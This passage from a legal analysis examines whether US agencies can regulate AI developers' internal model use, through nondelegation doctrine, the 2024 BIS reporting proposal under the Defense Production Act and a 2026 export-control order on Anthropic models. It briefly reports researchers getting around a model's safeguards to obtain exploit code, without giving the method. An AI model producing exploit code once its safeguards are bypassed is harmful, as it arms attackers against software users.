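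### FCC v. Consumers' Research

The next big test of the doctrine concerned a fund that telecommunications companies must pay into. The fund subsidizes service for people in rural areas, people with low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the programs, one of which usually takes $9.25 a month off a poor household's phone bill. Every quarter, the FCC divides the fund's expected costs by the companies' expected revenue, and each company pays the resulting percentage of its own revenue. The rate was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. Companies may pass the cost on to their customers.

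A nonprofit called Consumers' Research challenged the scheme, along with a phone company and several consumers. The full Fifth Circuit ruled for them. It doubted that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance and that the FCC could rely so heavily on a private company to work out the figures. It held that the two problems together made the scheme unconstitutional, without deciding whether either would do so alone.

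On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court reversed 6–3. Justice Kagan wrote the opinion, and Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh, Barrett and Jackson joined it.

The challengers' main argument was that the payments are taxes, and that Congress must set a rate or a cap for any tax. Kagan replied that the Court had twice refused to make a special rule for taxes. She also thought the proposed rule would produce absurd results, because a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would be upheld while a law with detailed limits but no number would be struck down.

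Kagan then applied the ordinary test. The act lets the FCC raise an amount "sufficient" for its programs, which the challengers said set a minimum but no maximum. She thought the word set both. Someone asked to order sufficient food for five people would not be following the instructions if they ordered 500 pizzas.

That limit would mean little if the FCC could design any program it liked, so the majority also looked at what the money was for. The act names the groups who should benefit and says the services they get must be affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by a substantial majority of residential customers. Congress called universal service an "evolving" level of service, which can change within those limits. Kagan saw no problem with this, since a program that promised everyone a landline would have become obsolete long ago.

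That part of the opinion is the most useful for AI. Congress could set the criteria for danger and let an agency apply them to each new generation of models, since it cannot list the dangerous abilities of models that do not exist yet.

The opinion also shows that an agency can win such a case and still lose some of its power. The act says the FCC "shall consider" several criteria when it chooses services, and the FCC had long held that a service need not meet them all. The majority read the criteria as requirements. Gorsuch accused the majority of rewriting the act to save it, and warned that some existing broadband subsidies might now be illegal. In *Gundy*, too, the statute survived because Kagan read it to give the attorney general less power than its words suggested. In practice, nondelegation arguments often narrow a statute, much as the major questions doctrine does, even though the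 formal remedy is to strike it down.

Gorsuch, in a dissent that Thomas and Alito joined, applied the existing test and found that the act failed it. He argued that because the power to tax is so important, Congress has to set the rate or at least a cap. He even defended the $5 trillion cap, because members of Congress would have to explain their votes for it. He cited the near doubling of the FCC's spending since 1998, after inflation, as evidence that the act did not restrain the agency. Kagan answered that some programs were only starting in 1998. Measured from 1999, the companies' payments had grown from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Her baseline seems fairer, but neither comparison is much evidence of what the act would allow the FCC to do next year.

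Kavanaugh wrote separately that he was content with the old test because he thought the major questions doctrine and the end of *Chevron* deference had already addressed much of the concern about broad delegations. He was more troubled by independent agencies, whose heads the president cannot fire at will, and suggested that the Court might apply a stricter nondelegation test to them. A stricter test for those agencies would not affect Commerce, which answers to the president, but it could affect a new AI commission if Congress protected its members from removal.

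Only three justices are now clearly on record for a stricter approach. Roberts joined Gorsuch's dissent in *Gundy* but Kagan's majority opinion in *Consumers' Research*, where the challengers did not ask the Court to replace the test. If the three justices already on record held their positions, a challenger seeking a new test would need to win over two of Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett.

### Handing power to private bodies

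A separate rule limits the power government can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. It called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules had interests opposed to those of the people who had to obey them.

Congress tried again with a statute under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards only advised the agency, which made the decision.

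In *Consumers' Research*, the private party was the Universal Service Administrative Company, a nonprofit owned by an association of phone companies. It estimates the fund's costs and adds up the companies' revenue forecasts. The challengers said that the FCC rubber-stamped these figures. The majority held that it does not matter how often an agency changes the advice it receives, as long as the advice cannot take effect without the agency's approval. The FCC also appoints the company's board, approves its budget and hears appeals from its decisions. The company may not make policy.

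The majority also rejected the Fifth Circuit's combination theory, reasoning that an agency may lawfully both follow adequate guidance from Congress and take advice from a private body. Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation. The dissenters did not reach the question.

These cases matter for AI because the government has few people who can test an advanced model, so lawmakers are tempted to rely on private auditors. An auditor could examine a developer's security and report to Commerce, which would decide whether the developer has complied with Part B (tests and security before in-house use). A court would almost certainly allow this because it is very close to the arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite*.

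The law is less settled if a developer cannot use its model without the auditor's certificate. An independent auditor does not compete with the developer, so the arrangement lacks the worst feature of *Carter Coal*, which was giving private firms power over their competitors. But if the auditor also writes the standard and nobody in government can overrule it, a private firm is deciding what the developer may do. The arrangement would be much safer from a nondelegation challenge if Commerce wrote the standard and heard appeals.

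A body run by the largest developers would be the riskiest choice. If its members could set binding security requirements for smaller companies, they could choose requirements that only the largest developers could afford. Congress could still ask the body for advice.

### Three clauses

The limits are easiest to see in a hypothetical statute, such as an AI act whose main clause lets the Commerce Department "regulate AI in the public interest."

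The Court has upheld "public interest" standards before, most famously for broadcast licenses. Kagan stressed that the phrase takes its meaning from the purposes of the particular statute and does not refer to the general welfare. The broadcasting act had many other provisions that judges could use to interpret it. An act containing only this clause would give them no such guidance, and it would cover a technology used in nearly every industry. It would look much like the statute in *Schechter Poultry* and would probably be unconstitutional even under the current test.

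If the act also had detailed findings and a list of specific dangers, a court could use them to limit the clause and would probably uphold it. But the major questions doctrine would then apply, and a judge would be unlikely to read "public interest" as authorizing Part C.

Now suppose the clause let Commerce "require measures to reduce risk of mass-casualty harm from covered models", and the act defined covered models. This is much better because it identifies the harm and the models, so a court could strike down a rule about copyright or spelling mistakes. It is at least as specific about its aim as the air quality standard in *Whitman*.

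The clause's weak point is the word "reduce", which doesn't specify an amount. A developer could argue that Commerce might demand anything from a one-page checklist to a complete shutdown, since both reduce risk. Unlike "requisite" and "sufficient", "reduce" contains no upper limit. A court would probably infer one from the rest of the act, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words. The clause would therefore probably survive, and it would support most of Part B. A system of advance approval for research would raise a major questions problem because "measures" may not clearly include it, and Commerce might well lose on that issue.

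The last clause requires Commerce to "adopt whatever standards an industry body sets." The industry body would therefore decide what the rule contains, even though Commerce would issue it. The clause would very likely fail under *Carter Coal*, particularly if some developers controlled the body and others did not. It also gives no guidance about what the standards should achieve.

Changing "shall adopt" to "may adopt, reject or modify" would fix the private delegation problem, though the act would still need a principle for Commerce to follow. Congress can also adopt private standards that already exist, as it did with the manufacturers' manual in the electric motor case. Congress could read the manual before voting, so it gave the association no power over future rules.

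### Is the doctrine looser for national security?

The doctrine is probably looser where the president has constitutional powers. Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that it plays "an even more limited role" in national security and foreign policy. Gorsuch partly agreed, accepting that delegations raise fewer problems in foreign affairs, where the Constitution already gives the president many powers. For example, a 1794 act let the president impose embargoes whenever he thought public safety required it.

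Thomas went further in his dissent from the Supreme Court's 2026 tariff decision. As Del Terzo describes it, he argued that Congress may give the president power over foreign commerce without the usual limits on delegation. Root (2026) objects strongly to this view in *In Tariffs Dissent, Clarence Thomas Embraced a Dangerous Theory of Executive Power*. No majority has adopted that view, and the other opinions in the case dealt with what the statute meant.

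A statute about sending AI models abroad could therefore probably be valid with less guidance than one about domestic business. The same argument is much harder to make for internal AI development. When an American company uses its own model on its own computers, the president has no obvious power over the activity except what Congress gives him. A connection to defense may not be enough to change that. In 1952 the Court refused to let President Truman seize the country's steel mills, although he said the army needed the steel for the Korean War.

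The government would have a better case if the statute covered only models built for the military, or only access by foreign governments. If the statute covered in-house research in general, Congress would be unwise to omit standards and hope that judges treat the whole subject as national security.

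## The 2024 proposal to make AI developers report training runs

The federal government has come close once to adopting a standing rule on internal AI development, relying on a defense statute from 1950 for authority. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to make companies report on the most powerful AI models they were building or planned to build. The department was also to require reports from anyone who acquired a computing cluster large enough to train such models. BIS, the Commerce office that surveys defense-related industries, published a proposed regulation to implement these requirements in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024.

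The proposal closely resembled Part A of the example rule, which requires reports on training runs and in-house use. The arguments over the proposal are therefore a good guide to whether Commerce could adopt Part A without a new act of Congress.

### What developers would have had to report

The proposal would have required companies to report any training run that used more than 10²⁶ computational operations. BIS noted that very few models then in use, if any, had needed that much. Companies would also have had to report any cluster with very fast connections between its machines and a theoretical maximum speed above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would complete 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, or in about a month at a more realistic 40% of the maximum. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded these thresholds.

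Developers would have had to report training runs whether or not they released anything. Each quarter, a developer would have told BIS about the runs it planned for the next six months. A run planned for September, for example, would have appeared in the notice of April 15, which covered plans up to October 15. BIS would then have sent questions, and the developer would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to complete any partial answers and seven days to respond to requests for clarification, though it could have asked for more time on those two deadlines. BIS might well have known, before training began, how the company intended to protect the model.

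The questions had to cover the company's training and development activities, the ownership and security of its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the results of its safety tests, and any other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. BIS also reserved the right to ask about other topics. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, called the proposal a dry, procedural measure that required little more than an occasional email, but he thought the open-ended questions would give BIS "extremely broad and flexible" powers to gather information.

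These questions could have covered much of a company's in-house use of AI. BIS could have asked about a company's use of one model to write code for its successor, because that is an activity related to developing a model. But BIS would not have learned about a small model trained only to run AI experiments if the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and had no larger project to report.

It was also unclear how the threshold applied to training done in stages. BIS defined a training run as any process by which a model learns from data, including later fine-tuning, but did not say whether a developer had to add the stages together. A developer that used 8 × 10²⁵ operations in one stage and 4 × 10²⁵ in the next might have argued that it had nothing to report because neither stage alone reached the threshold.

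The proposal would not have required companies to test their models. A developer that had run no safety tests would have had no results to report. Developers also would not have had to wait for BIS to read their answers before they started training.

### What section 705 authorizes

BIS relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA), which lets the president obtain information and require reports from anyone as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the act. The section expressly covers "industry studies" of how well American industry can support the national defense. President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in a 2012 order, and the department delegated it to BIS.

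In its earlier one-off surveys, including the one on AI in 1994, BIS sent a questionnaire to an industry's companies and wrote a long assessment of the results, according to Bullock. It still conducts such surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that BIS would survey about 500 organizations on 3D printing and similar manufacturing methods.

BIS followed the same pattern in its first step under Biden's order, sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the most powerful models. The September proposal would have turned this survey into a reporting duty with no end date.

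BIS connected the reporting duty to defense by pointing out that manufacturers already used AI in military aircraft, intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. It said the government needed to know whether American companies would produce enough suitable models, and whether those models would be reliable and hard to sabotage. The government also had to prepare the defense industry for enemies who used AI to develop weapons. BIS therefore wanted the results of tests for several dangerous abilities, including self-replication and helping people make biological weapons.

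### Is the DPA only for emergencies?

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the DPA grants emergency powers and that AI was not an emergency. Some members of Congress had already objected to the order on similar grounds. At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative Nancy Mace called this use of the DPA "executive overreach and quite frankly illegal", The Washington Times (2024) reported. Representative Gerry Connolly replied that Congress was doing nothing about AI, so the president had an obligation to act. But the president gains no power over private companies when Congress fails to pass a bill, so Connolly's reply is a poor legal defense, though it may be a good political one.

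The emergency objection is hard to reconcile with the DPA's text. Section 705 does not require an emergency, and the act's general provisions refer to meeting defense needs in peacetime as well as in a crisis. A bill pending in 2026 would add an emergency requirement to a different DPA power, which lets the president make companies put government orders first. Its sponsors would have little need to add that requirement if it already applied to the whole act.

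President George H. W. Bush gave the objectors some support when he signed a renewal of the DPA in 1992. According to Bullock, he said that collecting industrial data under section 705 in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who owned and worked in businesses. But this sounds more like a complaint about what the section allowed in peacetime than a claim that it did not apply, since Bush would then have had less reason to worry about the intrusion.

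### Were the reports about defense?

A better objection is that BIS wanted the information for something other than defense. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a policy brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, argued roughly as follows:

1. The president may use section 705 only to collect information that helps to administer the DPA.
2. The DPA is about making sure that the country has the goods and services it needs for national defense.
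3. Biden's order was mainly about other things, such as bias, fraud and the labeling of AI-generated content.
4. So section 705 did not authorize the order's reporting duty.

The first premise is right and is the most important legal point against the proposal. A president cannot use section 705 to demand information from any industry simply because he wants it.

The third premise is much weaker. Biden's order had many aims, but BIS justified its proposal with several pages of reasons about military equipment and the defense industry, not bias or fraud. A court would review BIS's rule and the reasons BIS gave for it, so a complaint about the rest of the order would matter little.

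Mehra also observed that past presidents had used the DPA to deal with shortages, and that AI was not in short supply. This is a reasonable point about the president's power to direct production, but it is less persuasive about section 705, because the government may need a survey to find out whether a shortage exists or is coming.

The two sides disagreed less than it seems. Mehra thought courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities if the aim was to protect against foreign adversaries. So she mainly objected to Biden's purposes and the breadth of his demands, both of which a later president could change.

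Bullock defended the proposal by pointing to the DPA's definition of "national defense", which includes energy production, homeland security, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure. He also noted that presidents of both parties had long used the DPA for purposes outside military production. For example, the government used it to supply California with natural gas during the energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. Bullock quoted James Baker, a former federal judge who had studied the DPA as a tool for governing AI. Baker expected demands for information from AI companies to cause controversy, but he wrote in 2021 that "Section 705 is clearly written and the authority it presents is strong."

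The broad definition helps BIS, but the history helps it less than Bullock suggests. Supplying gas and collecting information depend on different parts of the DPA, and a president can stretch one part for years without anyone asking a court to rule on another. The definition also names energy but not AI. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026) describes a more recent example, the Trump administration's plan to use DPA funding to raise fuel output and lower prices, and the same points apply to it. BIS had a simpler, stronger argument that the military and its suppliers use AI and will need more of it.

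### A permanent watch on one industry

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told a House hearing that Biden's executive order would let the government surveil an entire industry for risks unrelated to production. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected that companies would have to keep reporting indefinitely.

Bullock answered that nothing in the DPA forbids a continuing survey. Section 705 supports him, since it lets the president require people to keep records as well as answer questions. A one-time BIS assessment would also go out of date quickly, because the industry changes every few months.

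Chilson's point about risks is harder to answer, and it applies to some questions more than others. BIS had a good reason to ask how developers protected their weights, because a defense contractor can't rely on a model that an enemy has tampered with. But knowing whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon does little to help the government judge the industry's ability to supply the armed forces. BIS had already argued that the defense industry must prepare for such weapons. That links the question to defense, but the same reasoning would let the government question almost any industry whose products could be dangerous.

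The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made this problem worse when it announced that the reports would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability". Section 705 does not let BIS set such standards, so a developer could have quoted this line to argue that the defense study was an excuse for safety regulation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the reason that the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, gave for adding a citizenship question to the census, because it appeared contrived.

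Questions about in-house use might have been easier to defend than questions about dangerous abilities. If a developer's models do much of its research, the company can build better models faster, possibly including models for the military. The size of that speedup is part of the capabilities of an American industry, which section 705 lets the government study.

### How the proposal would fare now

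The Supreme Court had ended *Chevron* deference less than three months before BIS published the proposal, so a court would have looked for the best reading of section 705. The words "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" are about as clear a grant of discretion as Congress writes, because "appropriate" alone can signal delegated discretion under *Loper Bright* and "in his discretion" makes the grant explicit. The section would probably also count as a grant of discretion under Hickman and Wildermuth's scheme for sorting delegations, since its general words apply to one specific subject, the collection of information.

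But section 705 gives the president discretion only over which information to collect for the purposes of the DPA, not over what those purposes are. A court would decide for itself what "national defense" means and what counts as administering the act, and would then ask whether BIS had chosen its questions reasonably within those limits.

Mehra proposed a useful way to apply the limits, citing *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision about a statute that let the president act as he "shall deem necessary" to make government purchasing more efficient. By her account, the appeals court still required a clear connection, or "nexus", between his order and the statute's purposes. Questions about planned training runs and the security of weights would probably pass that test. The open-ended category is riskier for BIS because the connection would depend on what BIS eventually asked. A court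 might therefore uphold the duty to report but let a developer refuse a particular question, such as one about bias in hiring software.

A developer would also invoke the major questions doctrine, and could cite *Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff decision. Before that decision, Ward (2025) warned in *Is Mobilization a Major Question?* that the DPA uses the kind of broad language the Court had recently found unclear. Ward heads the Pentagon's Industrial Base Division, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the weakness of a statute his department needs. He also noted that courts have decided almost no DPA cases, which leaves the government with few precedents to cite.

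Still, the comparison with the tariff case mostly favors BIS. Section 705 expressly mentions reports, whereas the emergency statute in that case never mentioned tariffs. Agencies also routinely ask companies for information, so a reporting rule should raise less suspicion than a president's claim to Congress's power to tax.

The cost was also small. BIS estimated that the reports would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year, about the working time of two and a half employees. At $200 an hour, that comes to $1 million a year. The estimate may well have been too low, given how many questions BIS could ask, but even fifty times as much would be only $50 million.

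Mehra thought the order could raise a major question anyway. She argued that compliance might delay AI products and put American companies at a disadvantage, and she pointed to the 694 AI bills that state legislators had introduced in 2024. A delay would be expensive, but BIS did not propose to make anyone wait for permission. The state bills show political interest in AI, which is some help to a challenger, but they do not show that requiring reports from at most 15 companies is an extraordinary use of power.

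Ward's warning seems more relevant to the uses of the DPA that worried him most. He imagined a president ordering defense contractors to build new weapons before filling existing orders, at a cost of billions of dollars. A court could easily decide that such an order raises a major question and that section 705 does not.

BIS would therefore probably have won on the basic duty to report training runs and security measures. It would have had more trouble defending its questions about dangerous abilities, and the most trouble defending its claim that it could ask about anything else it chose. Mehra's point about the purposes of the DPA is a reasonable argument against parts of the rule, so Bullock was somewhat too confident in thinking it hard to make even a reasonable argument that the rule was illegal.

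### Why no developer sued

BIS never finished the rule, so there was no final action to challenge. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation would also have struggled to establish standing, since it was not an AI developer and would have had nothing to report.

Developers could perhaps have challenged the mandatory survey of January 2024, but they had little to gain. Leading companies had already promised to share similar information with the government voluntarily, and refusing to answer would have looked bad. According to Bullock, none of the leading developers that commented on the September proposal objected to mandatory reporting in principle. Anthropic asked BIS to require notices twice a year instead of quarterly, allow more time for answers, and handle the information securely. OpenAI wanted BIS to ask only for standardized information relevant to national security, and to limit how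 it used the answers.

The companies' silence is weak evidence that the proposal was lawful. A company may accept a legally doubtful requirement because a lawsuit would cost more than compliance. Part C of the example rule, which requires approval before a model automates AI research, would give them a much stronger reason to sue.

### What happened to the order and the DPA

Bullock expected BIS to adopt some version of the proposal unless the next administration changed course, which it did. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to review their actions under the order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his AI policy. BIS never issued a final rule.

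The revocation removed the president's instruction to collect the reports, but it did not change section 705 or the separate 2012 order that gave Commerce the power to use it. A later president could therefore tell BIS to propose the same rule again without action by Congress, as long as the DPA was in force.

That condition has become serious because most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, and Congress has lately renewed it for a few months at a time. The authorities lapsed in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress then revived them until January 30, 2026, and that the annual defense act extended them to September 30.

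The latest extension is part of a stopgap spending act, whose text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the expiry date to December 11, 2026. The president signed the act on September 2, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). As of early December 2026, section 705 will expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

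The House Financial Services Committee has approved a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, by 41 votes to 0. The bill would keep the DPA in force until September 2031. It would also raise the maximum fine for refusing to provide information under section 705 from $10,000 to $100,000, though even that would be small for a large AI developer. It would forbid the president to use section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, which would have little effect on reports about training runs. The bill had not become law and had no Senate companion when the Congressional Research Service described it in August 2026.

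Short renewals cause much more trouble for a standing rule than for a survey. BIS can send a questionnaire while the DPA is in force and wait for the next renewal before sending another. But under the 2024 proposal, developers would have owed a notice on October 15, 2025, during the lapse. If Congress lets the DPA expire on December 11, 2026, the next date on that schedule, January 15, 2027, would also fall in a lapse.

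A developer might not have to file on such a date. The DPA protects some existing commitments when its powers expire. For example, the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* says agencies may continue carrying out priority contracts they have already awarded. A quarterly report is not a contract, so a developer could argue that its duty to report ended when the government's power to demand reports did. Congress could rule out this argument by making section 705 permanent. It has already exempted four other sections from the expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

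## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) to bar some Anthropic employees from using the company's newest models without a license. Most of the people affected by the order were customers, but it also covered foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic inside the United States. Commerce has therefore used ECRA at least once to control in-house use of an AI model. The order's legality depends largely on what counts as an export, and no court is known to have ruled on that.

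### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

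On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that, until further notice, the company needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

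The order expressly included "deemed" exports, which happen inside the United States. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* says that release to Anthropic's own foreign employees now required a license. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2021), a foreign person is anyone who is not a citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of a few protected groups, such as refugees. An engineer in San Francisco on a temporary work visa was therefore a foreign person. This part of the order did not depend on a sale, and Commerce could have written it the same way for a model that Anthropic never released.

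Lutnick partly lifted the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he allowed a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also allowed Anthropic's own foreign employees to use it. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Formally, Anthropic's foreign employees could then use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, even though Fable 5 is the version with more safeguards.

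On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick's final letter listed three commitments by the company: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Spencer Fane.

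### The letter and its two legal grounds

BIS normally controls exports through published regulations. Whether a company needs a license depends on the item, the reason for controlling it and its destination (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). Instead of publishing a rule, BIS can send one company an "is informed" letter, which privately tells it that it now needs a license for something. The requirement applies at once, without public comment.

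Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. But the article calls this one unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national in the world.

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. One was 15 C.F.R. 744.22, an export regulation that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds this citation odd for an order that covered all foreigners. It adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

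Commerce could reply that the regulation also covers diversion, and that a user in a friendly country might pass on what they get from the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern, but says a worldwide requirement on this ground appears to be unprecedented. The diversion argument seems weakest for Anthropic's own staff, because the company knows who they are and what they do. Commerce would need some reason to think that a Canadian engineer in California was likely to help a foreign intelligence service.

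The other source was a provision of ECRA, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which tells Commerce to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)" and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress has therefore clearly approved the use of a letter, but the provision applies to technology that has been "identified". Under subsection (a), the president leads an interagency process to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and that process must include a period for public comment. Unless the government had already identified models like these, Commerce skipped the step this power depends on.

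On June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process and, if not, why it thought it could bypass it (Members of Congress, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the department's "is informed" letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because such letters follow a different process from license applications. That may be a good enough answer for section 744.22, but it does not address section 4817, where Congress required several agencies to take part in identifying the technology.

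### Is a model something ECRA controls?

Even a properly issued letter can require a license only for an export, reexport or transfer of an "item". Congress defined an item as a commodity, software or technology, and technology includes information "necessary for the development, production, or use of an item".

A model's weights fit these words fairly well, because anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. BIS took this view in January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models.

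As of May 2026, that rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect, although nobody enforced it and many people now describe it as rescinded. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and had started to rescind it. A year later, GAO, Congress's audit office, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the department had not taken the steps needed to rescind it.

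Commerce could therefore have relied on a control already in its own regulations, at least for weights. This would have been embarrassing, since the department had called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Lutnick instead applied his order to the two "models". Mayer Brown thinks this was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology, and notes that Lutnick did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

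Harvard Law Review considers the exception for published software a plausible way for Anthropic to avoid the order. That seems difficult, because anyone could use Fable 5 but Anthropic had not given anyone a copy. The exception would not help with a model that stays in-house.

### What counts as an export, and what counts as a release

ECRA gives "export" two meanings. The first is sending an item out of the United States "in any manner". If Anthropic copied its weights to a data center in London, that would be an export, even if Anthropic owned the data center. Congress told the president to apply the controls regardless of the type of transaction and specifically mentioned "inter-company" arrangements.

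The second meaning is the deemed export, which the statute describes as "the release or transfer of technology or source code" to a foreign person in the United States. BIS treats this as an export to the country where the person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Giving the weights to a French engineer in San Francisco would therefore count as exporting them to France.

Lutnick's order also covered "in-country" transfers, which ECRA defines as a change of use or user "within the same foreign country". That definition would not cover a transfer between two American teams within the United States.

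For most of Anthropic's foreign staff, the order's effect depends on what counts as a "release". BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release must reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review notes that under this rule "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and "potential access" is not one either.

A foreign engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office who works directly with the weights, and can examine or copy them, has received the technology. A foreign colleague who only types questions into an internal chat window and reads the answers has never seen the weights, architecture or source code, and is in much the same position as a customer with a subscription. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes this kind of use as access to a capability "rather than possession of technology".

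BIS's past advice supports this distinction. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June 2026. *Skidmore* respect depends partly on an agency's consistency, so a judge applying it to BIS's views might well count these opinions against the order.

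Commerce could reply in two ways. First, it might say that access to a model is as good as a release if users can copy the model's abilities through distillation. In distillation, someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. The counterargument in Harvard Law Review is an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, but BIS does not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This counterargument is strong because the limit comes from Congress as well as BIS, in a statute that refers to "technology or source code".

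The second reply is that a model's answers may be technology. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the definition of technology arguably covers a model's output if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem with "release", since the user plainly receives the answer. The same reasoning could apply inside a company, for example if a model wrote a working attack for a foreign engineer testing it.

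But the output theory supports a much narrower order than the one Lutnick wrote, because most answers have nothing to do with a controlled item. To justify banning all use by foreigners, Commerce would have to say that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration attack. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described the bypass as making a "cyber weapon" operable.

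### Why the House passed a bill on remote access

In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend ECRA to let BIS control foreigners' remote access to controlled American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown treat the bill as evidence that BIS did not already have this power, since the House would otherwise have had little reason to pass it.

The inference is reasonable but not decisive. A single chamber in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law. The definitions in ECRA and the three advisory opinions are better evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

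The bill would change much less for internal AI development than for cloud services. It could cover the foreign engineer who uses the chat window, but it would not affect an American who used the same window, because it deals with foreign access.

### How far the commentators disagree

Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review disagree less about the order's legal basis than their wording suggests. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while an essay in the Review called the export regulations a "strained fit". Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and relied on Anthropic's description of it. He thought a control on weights was the "cleanest fit" and that it was "far from clear" that remote use is an export at all. The Harvard essay focuses on remote use and agrees in a footnote that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

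On the evidence so far, they are both right, but about different people. Commerce probably lacked the power to apply the order to customers and to employees who only used the models through an interface. It had a good argument that a deemed export was taking place when foreign employees handled the weights. But it would still have needed a valid ground for requiring the license, and both grounds Lutnick cited have problems.

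### How export controls escape ordinary review

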